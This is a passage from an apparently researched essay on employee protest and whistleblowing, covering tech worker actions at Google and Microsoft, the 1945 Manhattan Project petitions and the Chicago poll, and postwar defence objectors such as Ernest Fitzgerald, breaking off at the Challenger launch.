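Fraud has a legal definition, a sum of money that somebody lost and an authority whose job is to act on it. Disputes about lawful technology often have none of these, so whether the findings about fraud apply to them depends on why reporting fraud worked.

The best reason to apply these studies to technology firms is that employees often know things that nobody else does. Dyck and colleagues found that people with access to inside information were more likely to expose a fraud, because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work. A safety tester at an AI company is in the same position. Executives may approve a release because bad test results never reached them, and a report could then change their minds, whether or not the release is legal. Stubben and Welch's results make this more plausible, since many of the reports they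 studied were not about fraud.

But in many disputes about lawful technology, executives already have the facts. An employee who objects to a military contract tells them only that some of the staff dislike it. An internal hotline is unlikely to help, because the managers who receive the complaint are the ones who chose the project. And if Wilde is right that accused firms improve because they fear regulators, firms have much less reason to improve when no regulator can act.

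Bad publicity could put pressure on firms in place of a regulator, but investors may not react to a protest against a lawful and profitable product as they do to allegations of fraud. Share prices drop after whistleblowing news, perhaps mostly because investors expect fines or suspect that the firm's profits are not real. Such a protest gives them neither reason to sell, and some might even buy if it convinced them that the product was powerful.

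Displacement is also much less of a problem in fraud cases. When a contractor stops overcharging the government, no competitor takes over the overcharging, so Wilde could treat better accounting at the accused firm as a real improvement. A similar study of AI companies that cancelled dangerous projects could overstate what their employees achieved, because a competitor might take up the same work.

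Rewards are the hardest part to transfer from fraud cases to warnings about lawful hazards. A whistleblower's award comes out of the money a firm has to pay, and a firm that has broken no law pays nothing. A government could fund awards for these warnings, but it would have to decide which ones deserved an award without a court ruling or a measurable loss to go by. Rewards might also cause more resentment among colleagues than they do in fraud cases, since many colleagues would not think anything wrong had happened. Retaliation is probably a problem in both settings, because managers can resent an embarrassing objection even when it concerns something lawful.

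The findings about hidden hazards therefore seem to carry over much better than those about penalties and rewards. But a danger that would otherwise be lawful may involve fraud if the firm has broken a promise about safety. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its defence contracts. Branson Kenneth Fowler, a former director of engineering at Raytheon who had brought the suit, received $1,512,000 (18% of the settlement), according to the Department of Justice. Without those requirements in the contracts, the same weak security might have been legal.

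Staff at AI companies could be in a similar position. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case misstated the results of its safety test. If it had made the same statement to a government customer to win a contract, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act, even if no law prevented the company from releasing the model. An engineer could not sue on this basis if the company described the danger honestly and released the model anyway.

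## Counts of tech worker actions since the 1980s

Employees' objections to lawful conduct seldom appear in court records, so researchers mostly rely on newspapers to count them. Abdalla searched an archive of American newspapers for articles about workers at Google and Microsoft, and found 11,859 published up to March 2025. Judging by their titles, 1,201 might have described something workers had done. After reading those in full, he and a colleague kept 154 articles and extracted 153 actions, the earliest from the late 1980s. An action could be anything a person or group did on purpose to advance a political or social goal, from a lawsuit over pay to a sit-in over a cloud contract.

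The list therefore includes an objection only if a newspaper in the archive reported it, in an article that matched the search terms and whose title revealed the objection. The list has nine resignations in protest but no quiet ones. It also has no category for refusing to build a product, although nine Google engineers refused in 2018 to build a security feature the company needed for military contracts.

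The other main source is the Collective Action in Tech archive, which former tech workers, union organisers and a sociologist set up. Its founders searched news databases for articles in which a word such as "employee" appeared near one such as "petition", "strike" or "open letter", according to *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022). The archive covers the whole industry, including delivery drivers and warehouse staff, but includes only collective actions.

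When Abdalla compared the two lists, about 40% of the actions overlapped. If this means that he found 40% of the archive's actions at Google and Microsoft, and if the two searches were independent, his would have caught about 40% of all the collective actions that newspapers reported. The true share could be lower, because both searches easily find large walkouts and miss small meetings. But the lists also have different inclusion rules, which reduces the overlap.

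Even among actions that reach the news, a few get much of the attention. In *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, Anonymous and Chau matched 477 actions in the archive to discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with software engineers. The top ten actions (2%) drew 47% of the comments. Actions without blue-collar, contract or gig workers received 4.5 times as many comments as those with them. Comments measure readers' interest rather than editors' choices, but editors probably consider what readers want.

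### The rise and fall in reported actions

Anonymous leaks to the media featured in 22% of the actions at Google and Microsoft, as did passive internal protests such as petitions and forum posts. Lawsuits were the next most common, at 16%. Before 2015, workers mostly sued or leaked. Internal protests became common later, and workers also began to protest in public and resign over their employer's conduct.

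The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status (28%), followed by diversity and identity (16%). Palestine and opposition to war together made up 14%, and AI ethics 5% (seven actions). Together, the causes that mostly concern what the companies build or whom they sell to (Palestine, war, AI ethics, immigration enforcement, censorship, climate and policing) account for 42 actions, or 27%. That is about one a year, too few to show whether this kind of protest rose or fell independently of disputes over pay.

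Reported actions of all kinds at the two companies peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. The archive shows a similar pattern across the industry. Its maintainers counted more than 100 actions in 2019, almost three times as many as in 2018. By 2021 the number had fallen to nearly 70, according to Nicholas Anway, a Harvard law student, though still far above the single action in 2012.

Part of the fall since 2019 reflects a change in workers' tactics. In MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022), two people who help run the archive said that workers had moved from open letters to unions. Tech workers formed 12 unions in 2021, more than in any earlier year. Each counts as one action in a simple tally, even though a union drive might take a year and an open letter a week.

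In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found that protests over social issues, such as military contracts, made labour activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together builds solidarity among employees and brings them into conflict with management.

Nobody seems to have continued the count to 2026. The Collective Action in Tech archive held 506 actions from 1969 to 2022. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), still listed that number after an update in July 2026. Collective Action in Tech now describes itself as a community of workers that began as a documentation project.

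Activism has continued. In July 2026 union leaders gave Google's executives a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and immigration enforcement are giving Silicon Valley workers new reasons to unionise. But we can't tell from a few large petitions whether the total number of actions has recovered.

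### What went with success

Boag and colleagues examined the archive's entries up to 2021 that were tagged "ethics". The 139 entries described 150 actions, since some covered more than one, such as a letter and a strike. The researchers sorted the actions using a list of 198 nonviolent methods published in 1973 by Gene Sharp, a scholar of nonviolent resistance. Nearly half (73) were letters or petitions. Protest meetings (13), protest strikes (11) and new institutions such as unions (9) were much less common, and workers had hardly tried most of Sharp's other methods. The count of letters and petitions partly reflects how the archive's founders searched for entries, because their search terms included "petition" and "letter".

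Boag and colleagues did not score each action as a success or failure. They based their conclusions about what works on labour theory and on campaigns they chose as examples, most of them successful, so their findings can't be used to give a success rate.

One lesson from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey is that workers need more power to win concessions that cost the employer more. In December 2016 tech workers began signing a pledge not to help build a registry of Muslims, which Donald Trump had suggested during his campaign. The pledge gained 2,843 signatures, and companies including Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made similar commitments. The companies were turning down a project that did not yet exist, so V (the value of the project to the firm) was close to zero. In 2019 hundreds of GitHub employees and more than 700 outside developers asked the company to cancel an existing contract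 with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. GitHub, which had tens of millions of users, kept the contract.

Persistence and outside events also seem to matter. In 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon stopped only in June 2020, during mass protests over the police murder of George Floyd, and at first only for a year. Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and letters had prepared a solution that Amazon could adopt once the pressure grew. This is plausible, but the protests alone might have been enough.

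Boag and colleagues also noticed that small protests had become less effective. In 2017 and 2018, campaigns by 1–3% of a company's staff sometimes won by creating bad publicity. Managers then learned that they could wait for the story to fade if staff only published a letter. Boag and colleagues think a strike by most of the staff would be much harder to wait out, but the archive had no example of one.

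### Reasons for optimism in 2020

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed the campaigns of 2013 to 2019 and asked whether their successes would last. He gave several reasons for AI workers' success. They were hard to replace, and the companies' products needed constant maintenance. The largest companies also sold to the public, which made them more sensitive to bad publicity than a firm like Palantir that relies on a few big clients. And AI researchers shared a culture, since they went to the same conferences and published on the same websites.

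However, few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet. Belfield also expected universities to train more AI specialists, which would weaken each one's position unless demand for them grew as fast. He wondered whether a larger and more varied community would stay as united.

His argument about scarcity now holds for a much smaller group, mainly AI researchers, whom companies have spent billions of dollars competing for. The tech industry cut more than half a million jobs between 2023 and May 2025, according to Daily Herald's *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*. Job postings for roles such as software developer fell more than twice as fast as those for other office jobs. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) attributes the loss of leverage to AI in particular.

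The argument about consumer-facing companies is harder to judge. Google depended on the public's goodwill in 2018 and still does, so that dependence can't explain why protests there would have become less effective.

Belfield's worry about unity may have been justified. In February 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and its internal message boards stayed quiet. One employee asked, "Where is the petition?" But employees may have kept quiet out of fear rather than agreement, and a count of public actions would be the same in either case.

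### What activists think works

Abdalla's ratings measure how risky and how effective activists think each action is. The risk score is the share of times people picked an action as the riskiest, minus the share of times they picked it as the least risky. The effectiveness score is calculated the same way. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and the table lists them for some actions that are usually lawful.

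| Action | Perceived risk | Perceived impact |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a union | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Striking | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Building a competing product | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Resigning with a public protest | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Refusing to build something | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Suing | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Resigning with an internal protest | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Petitions and other passive internal protest | 0.10 | −0.20 |
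| Reporting to a regulator | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Going to human resources | −0.03 | −0.58 |
| Protesting in public | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Resigning quietly | −0.05 | −0.75 |

The correlation of 0.58 between risk and impact, mentioned earlier, includes unlawful actions. Among the 23 that are usually lawful, it is about 0.5.

Activists seem to use the methods they rate highly much less often than other methods. Abdalla found ten efforts to unionise and one strike, compared with 33 petitions and other passive internal protests. This is probably because strikes and unions need far more people. Unions are also slow, so starting one would do little to stop a product release next month. When people rated immediate impact, the score for unions fell from 0.75 to 0.03, while strikes scored 0.75.

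Only five people completed the full set, but the rankings were very consistent between random halves of the answers (Abdalla found a correlation of 0.92). However, people who have been through the same campaigns could easily share the same mistakes about what works. For example, they expected little from reporting to a regulator, but Wilde found that companies misreported their finances less after employees complained to a federal agency. Both could be right, since Wilde's cases concerned financial misconduct rather than lawful contracts.

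### Whether success has become rarer

Abdalla writes that successes have become "increasingly infrequent". This is plausible, but his data can't show it, because he recorded what workers did and not whether it worked. His claim relies on contrasting famous victories in 2018 with well-known defeats since, but some early campaigns also failed, such as the one at GitHub, and some later ones succeeded. In 2021 more than 2,000 Apple employees petitioned against a newly hired executive, who then left the company. In 2025 staff at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter went on strike and won a minimum-salary formula.

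If success has become rarer, one possible cause is that employers have become harsher. Sum and colleagues describe retaliation as increasingly common. In 2024, Google fired more than 50 workers whom it accused of taking part in disruptive protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Firings increase the personal risk of acting (K), so they should mainly reduce the number of people who protest. They also reduce success if firms remove the best organisers or if the remaining group is too small to matter. Abdalla reports that companies now write contracts that bar them from cancelling under pressure from workers, which makes giving way more expensive.

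Scheiber's *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights* quotes an organiser who says workers are more interested in collective action but also "more precarious, more afraid". Some activists have adapted to the crackdown. Scheiber reports that about 1,200 Amazon employees used their job titles instead of their names to sign a 2025 letter about layoffs and the climate, and that the organisers checked their identities.

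A weaker job market should have similar effects, because workers have more to fear from losing their jobs and managers have less to fear from threats to resign. But the large layoffs began in late 2022, after the number of reported actions had started to fall, so they can't explain the start of the decline. A good test would compare AI researchers, who are still in demand, with other engineers at the same company. If the job market matters most, the researchers should still win about as often as staff did in 2018.

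Harder demands may explain more of the change. Google let its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon lapse after protests in 2018. The contract was worth $9 million, though many people saw it as a trial run for a $10 billion contract. Google has refused to drop Project Nimbus, an Israeli cloud contract worth $1.2 billion. Keeping Nimbus after giving up Maven doesn't necessarily mean that Google has become less responsive to protests.

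If so, demands that cost the company less should still succeed. Google's union has asked the company to offer voluntary exit packages before forcing anyone out. The union told TechSpot that more than 70,000 workers have received such offers since its campaign began. That fits the prediction, but a Google spokesperson said in 2025 that the campaign had not influenced the company, and Google may have preferred buyouts anyway.

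Changes in press coverage alone could make success look rarer. Suppose employees run 40 campaigns a year and win 10. If newspapers report every win and a third of the 30 defeats, readers see 10 wins in 20 campaigns, a success rate of 50%. If companies then start firing protesters, the defeats become more newsworthy. Once newspapers report all of them, the apparent success rate drops to the true rate of 25%.

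Coverage may also have shrunk because open letters are no longer new, or because the crackdown is "driving the organizing underground", as the researcher Emily Mazo told Scheiber. If organizing has moved underground, newspapers would also miss some of the wins.

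## The Manhattan Project scientists and the petitions of 1945

In 1945, scientists objected to the use of the atomic bomb, but the American government kept their main petition secret until 1958, so a count of protests based on newspapers would have missed them. The archives now hold the petition's drafts, most signers' job titles and the results of an anonymous poll taken the same month as the petition. Historians can use these records to estimate what share of those who could have signed did, which is rarely possible for a protest.

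The scientists worked for the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran under General Leslie Groves. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago developed the first nuclear reactor. Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, worked out how to produce plutonium. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs.

### Rotblat's exit

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, seems to be the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. He stayed until late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

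Security officers had compiled a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could easily disprove the accusation, but the head of intelligence still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure could not influence his colleagues because they did not know the real reason for it, and the work continued. He moved into medical physics and later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss nuclear weapons.

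Rotblat did not publish this story until 1985, and parts of it are in doubt. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British partly pushed him out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. The British were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists, and it suited them to remove non-British members from their team. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) found that his papers were inconsistent with some of his account. He may still have left for the reason he gave, but someone whose employer also wants him gone has less to lose by leaving.

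Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral doubts. Those who did usually told him they stayed on the project because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He heard these reasons either before he announced his departure or long after the war, so some of them may be hindsight.

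### The Franck Report

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven Chicago scientists wrote a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Nazi Germany. *The "Franck Report"* (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

The Franck Report argued mostly on strategic grounds. It said that other countries could build their own bombs within a few years, and that the United States would find it hard to win their trust for an international ban if it had used the weapon without warning. The report did not rule out a later attack on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

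Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives using the bomb would save. Project officials were so angry that they inked over some sentences in every copy of the report, according to Gene Dannen's edition of *The Franck Report* (1945).

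Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised him on the bomb, had a Scientific Panel made up of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June the panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) rejected a demonstration because the four could think of none likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that on 21 June the committee agreed with the panel.

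The report was probably too late in any case. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) notes that on 1 June, ten days before the date on the report, the committee had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible. Stimson's diary suggests that President Truman had decided by 6 June. Compton had told senior staff in Chicago that the committee existed, but apparently not what it was going to advise. The scientists were trying to influence a decision without knowing that the government had more or less made it.

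### Szilard's drafts and the Oak Ridge petitions

One of the seven was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped to start the project by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. In early 1945 he tried to reach Roosevelt again, with a letter of introduction from Einstein, but the president died without opening it. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who was unsympathetic. On 3 July Szilard began a petition instead.

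The cover letter Szilard sent with the petition to other sites sets out the main terms of the decision inequality before anyone had signed. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) accepted that the chance of changing events might be small (a low p). He said signers risked little more than the displeasure of the people in charge (a low K), but he thought it mattered that scientists went on record against the bomb on moral grounds (a high C). He pointed out that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, although those Germans would have risked their lives. He was trying to recruit signers, so he had a reason to play down the risk.

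The table compares his first draft, his final petition and the larger of two petitions from Oak Ridge.

| | Draft of 3 July | Petition of 17 July | Main Oak Ridge petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 59 | 70 | 67 |
| What it asked for | No atomic bombs in the present phase of the war | No atomic bombs unless Japan knows the detailed surrender terms and refuses them | A description and demonstration of the bomb, and time for Japan to consider surrender |
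| If Japan still refused | The United States might have to re-examine its position | The president should decide in the light of his moral responsibilities | Unrestricted use could follow |

In the draft, which survives as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared the American bombing of Japan with the German bombing of England. He cut both passages from the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). There he argued instead that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers acquired the bomb, and that being ahead obliged the United States to show restraint.

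Compton later wrote that the first draft had rejected any use of the bomb and that Szilard had to compromise to get signatures. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, disagrees. He finds the two versions "strikingly similar", because even the first said that the country might have to reconsider if Japan refused to surrender. He is right about the body of the text, but the closing request changed. The first version asked for a temporary ban with no stated exception, and the second added an exception if Japan refused to surrender. The softer version gained 11 signatures. Neither version asked for a demonstration, although later writers often said that Szilard's petition did.

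Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist who had signed in Chicago, took the petition to Oak Ridge. Howard Gest, a young chemist there, signed the version in the last column of the table. Decades later he went through the files and described them in a memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Another 18 people at Oak Ridge signed Szilard's first draft with a new ending, which said that Japan should first receive convincing warnings of a new weapon. The Army then stopped the petition from circulating, on the grounds that it revealed the project had a usable bomb.

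### How the petition missed Truman

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope that only the president's staff were supposed to open. On 24 July Compton wrote to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who forwarded the papers to Groves the next day. Groves kept them for about a week.

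The petitions reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and his staff filed them. The Interim Committee's secretary explained in a memorandum, which Gest reproduces, that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel, and that Truman was abroad. The first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Groves's delay may have made no difference. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Nichols had recommended sending the papers to the president, partly to show scientists that official channels worked. He told Groves that the papers "generally support the present plans" for the bomb and cited a poll of the Chicago scientists as evidence.

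### The Chicago poll

At Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels had asked scientists at the laboratory to choose one of five policies in a secret ballot. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. He dated the ballot to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. The vote probably took place on Thursday 12 July, before the first test of the bomb on 16 July.

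| Policy | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Give a public experimental demonstration, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
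| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Policies 2, 3 and 4 all mention a demonstration and together took 83% of the vote. Whether those voters wanted a demonstration instead of an attack depends on what they understood by a "military demonstration in Japan". Kirstein points out that the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target, but that people also used it as a euphemism for bombing cities.

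If voters took policy 2 to mean an attack, only 37% wanted a harmless demonstration first, and 61% favoured using the bomb on a Japanese target straight away. Nichols used the 61% figure in his memoirs. Compton seems to have read the poll in much the same way. When Washington asked for his opinion, he said his vote was with the majority and that the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than necessary (JF Ptak Science Books, 2008).

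Even on the most peaceful reading, only the 11% who chose policy 4 wanted a demonstration and nothing more. The rest of the 83% chose policy 2 or 3, both of which allowed full use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender. But most respondents did not endorse the government's plan either, since only 15% chose to leave the matter to military judgement and the government bombed Hiroshima without a demonstration of any kind.

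### How many signed

Daniels estimated that about two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting the patent division and the staff of the nearby Argonne Laboratory, which implies a staff of about 225. The 70 signers of the final petition would then be 31% of the scientists in Chicago. JF Ptak Science Books gives a figure of 250 scientists, which would make the share 28%. The true share is probably a little lower, because the signers included a technician and at least one physicist from Argonne, whom Daniels may not have counted.

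Roughly three in ten is a high rate for a petition. It is well above the 13% who had voted for policies 4 and 5, so most of the signers must have been willing to accept the use of the bomb in some circumstances. Fear of dissenting openly explains at most part of the gap between the 85% who rejected policy 1 in secret and the roughly 31% who signed a petition, because someone who wanted a demonstration could reasonably refuse to sign a text that did not ask for one.

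Including the two Oak Ridge petitions, about 155 people signed. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its height, so fewer than 0.2% of its workers signed. This low share is weak evidence about the workers' courage, because most did not know they were making a bomb and very few ever saw a petition.

### Chicago and Los Alamos compared

Nobody at Los Alamos signed. The usual explanation is that its staff were too busy. Byers describes them racing to assemble the bombs, while the Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems and begun to discuss the post-war world. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) also stresses that the Chicago staff had more time and distance for second thoughts.

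Workload probably explains why the seminars and the Franck Report came from Chicago, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of signatures at Los Alamos, because signing a petition takes a few minutes.

Secrecy affected all three sites. The Army ordered scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes. They got round this by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where those waiting could talk. Los Alamos was harder to reach because the Army cut off its telephone calls with Chicago and Oak Ridge before the test. David Hawkins, an assistant to Oppenheimer, could not recall scientists discussing targets until well into 1945, according to IEER's *Always the target*. The staff of Los Alamos knew better than anyone what the bomb could do, but they lacked news of other people's objections.

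The laboratories' directors also behaved differently. Compton disagreed with Szilard, but he commissioned a poll and passed the petition on. Oppenheimer thought scientists should not try to influence such decisions. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist whom Szilard had asked for help, later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos. Teller's letters make this less certain, because he told Szilard at the time that he was not convinced. The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos.

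It is therefore unknown how many people at Los Alamos would have signed the petition. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, might have. She heard about it and thought it was a good idea, though she believed the military had already decided.

Germany's defeat happened on the same day for everyone, so it can't explain the difference, but it does help to explain the timing. Both the Franck Report and Szilard's petition say that fear of a German bomb had justified the work, and few scientists openly questioned the work while that fear lasted.

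Personal ties better explain Oak Ridge. Gest had joined the project in Chicago because his former chemistry teacher, Charles Coryell, phoned to invite him, and the whole group moved to Oak Ridge in 1943. Wigner brought the petition to people who had worked in Chicago and still knew colleagues there. This fits the idea in threshold models that friends influence people more than strangers do. National background seems to have mattered less, since Szilard, Wigner and Teller were all Hungarian émigrés and did not agree.

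Three sites are too few to separate these causes reliably. Most likely, free time and old friendships let the protest start in Chicago and spread to Oak Ridge, while the director's opposition and a messenger's reluctance kept it out of Los Alamos.

The protest also started in Chicago, where it was least likely to work, because by July 1945 the Army could have finished the bomb without most of the signers there. At least a dozen of them worked in biology or health. A stoppage at Los Alamos could have delayed the bomb, but none of the petitions threatened to stop work, so Groves could ignore them without putting the schedule at risk. On the outcome scale, the campaign against using the bomb without warning rates at the first level, no change.

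### Those who refused to sign

Teller gave his reasons in a letter that survives in two copies, dated 2 and 4 July. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) admitted that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and said that no amount of protesting would "save our souls". He did not believe any agreement could outlaw one particular weapon. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, and that seeing the bomb used in combat might convince people that the next war would be fatal.

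Teller also denied that the accident of having invented the bomb gave scientists a right to decide how to use it. He thought that decision belonged to the public, so the scientists' duty was to end the secrecy. If Szilard did convince him, he wrote, he would quit rather than protest. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) transcribes the other copy with "keep working" instead of "quit working", which makes less sense in context.

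The obvious weakness in Teller's argument about democracy is that the public could not decide anything before August, because it did not know that the bomb existed. Szilard thought this was why the few who knew had to speak. Teller later concluded in his memoirs that Szilard was right about scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer was right that they knew too little about politics. He thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the plan.

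Two scientists at Oak Ridge, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition to Szilard's petition. They accused him of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for people with children at the front. They expected atomic bombs to become an "everyday implement of war", as earlier weapons had.

### What happened to the signers

Groves tried to punish Szilard. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, he wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser on 4 July for help against Szilard, whom the FBI was already following. After the war Groves kept looking for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets, but found none. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer guessed, in a letter to Szilard, that Groves did not want people to think dissent had slowed the work. Szilard left physics for biology and kept his freedom,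 but had little influence on nuclear policy.

The evidence conflicts on whether officials retaliated against the other signers. Officials later made lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when the signer had left the project. Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein sees continued surveillance but "no evidence of a post-petition purge". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes that few signers kept working on weapons, because many could not get security clearance and others objected to the work.

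None of these sources gives a rate of retaliation, and a rate would be hard to interpret because many scientists wanted to return to universities after the war, whether or not they had signed. To show that signing harmed careers, a historian would have to compare the 70 signers with Chicago colleagues of similar rank who did not sign. About 20 of the signers were junior scientists or research assistants, who had less fame to protect them than Szilard did. But signing did not end every signer's career. Gest received a certificate from Stimson thanking him for his work on the bomb, and became a professor of microbiology.

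### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima, the scientists turned to who would control atomic energy in peacetime. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, drafted by the War Department, which would have allowed military officers to run the programme. Scientists at the project's sites formed associations, joined them into a national federation, and lobbied Congress and the press. Szilard testified before a Senate committee chaired by Brien McMahon, who proposed a rival bill. Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

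The end of secrecy was probably the biggest change. In July 1945 the scientists could reach Truman only through Compton and Groves, who both disagreed with them. By October they could speak to newspapers and to members of Congress, who needed someone to explain the bomb. They also had more time, because they began lobbying while the May–Johnson bill was still before Congress, ten months before the final vote, whereas the Franck Report came after the committee had given its advice.

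They were also more united. Szilard's opponents could support the new campaign without changing their minds about Japan. Teller had already written that lifting secrecy was the one cause he felt entitled to work for. Ballantine had denounced Szilard's petition in July 1945, but in September he signed one that criticised Groves for suggesting America could keep its monopoly on the bomb.

The scientists had also gained bargaining power, since they were free to return to their universities and a peacetime programme would need some of them to stay. Their demand was easier to meet too, because the government could accept civilian control without giving up any bombs.

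On the outcome scale this was a third-level success, because Congress dropped the War Department's plan. Some of Truman's own advisers also disliked the plan, so the scientists do not deserve all the credit. The new commission went on building bombs. The Franck Report had called above all for international control to prevent an arms race, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

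## Objectors in aerospace and defence after 1945

Most of the scientists on the bomb project in 1945 had joined only for the war. Defence work then became a permanent career, and people who objected to some part of it could lose a salary, a pension and often a security clearance. The four cases below involve a civil servant who answered a senator's question, engineers who argued with their managers the night before a launch, academics who refused research money, and factory workers who proposed making different products.

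### Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5A

In November 1968 A. Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost expert at the US Air Force, testified to a congressional subcommittee about the C-5A, a huge transport aircraft that Lockheed was building. Senator William Proxmire asked whether it might cost $2 billion more than planned. Fitzgerald confirmed that it might, although the Air Force had wanted to keep the figure quiet.

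Within weeks of Ernest Fitzgerald's testimony to Congress, the Air Force withdrew his job tenure, saying he had been given it through a computer error. It then gave him trivial work, and in November 1969 announced it was abolishing his post to save money. In 1973 the Civil Service Commission ruled that the dismissal was improper and ordered the Air Force to take him back, though it did not find that his testimony was the reason. He returned to a lesser job and recovered his old one only in 1982. That year the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that he could not sue former President Nixon over the dismissal.

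Lockheed had won the C-5A under a "total package" contract, which set terms for both development and production before anyone had built the aircraft. A repricing formula let large overruns on the first batch raise the price of the second, so Lockheed had little reason to save money. The Pentagon stopped using such contracts in the early 1970s and bought 81 C-5As instead of the planned 120 or so. These are third-level changes on the outcome scale, but Fitzgerald deserves only part of the credit, because contractors were also losing money on total package contracts and disliked them. Lockheed kept the work and built 50 more C-5s in the 1980s.

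His case also helped build support for the 1978 law that banned reprisals against federal whistleblowers and set up the Merit Systems Protection Board. Other officials had seen the C-5A figures, but nobody recorded how many, so we can't calculate what share of those who saw them acted.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets, which had rubber O-rings to seal the joints between sections. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, warned in a memo that a failed seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning's launch, he and his colleagues told NASA by teleconference not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest launch so far.

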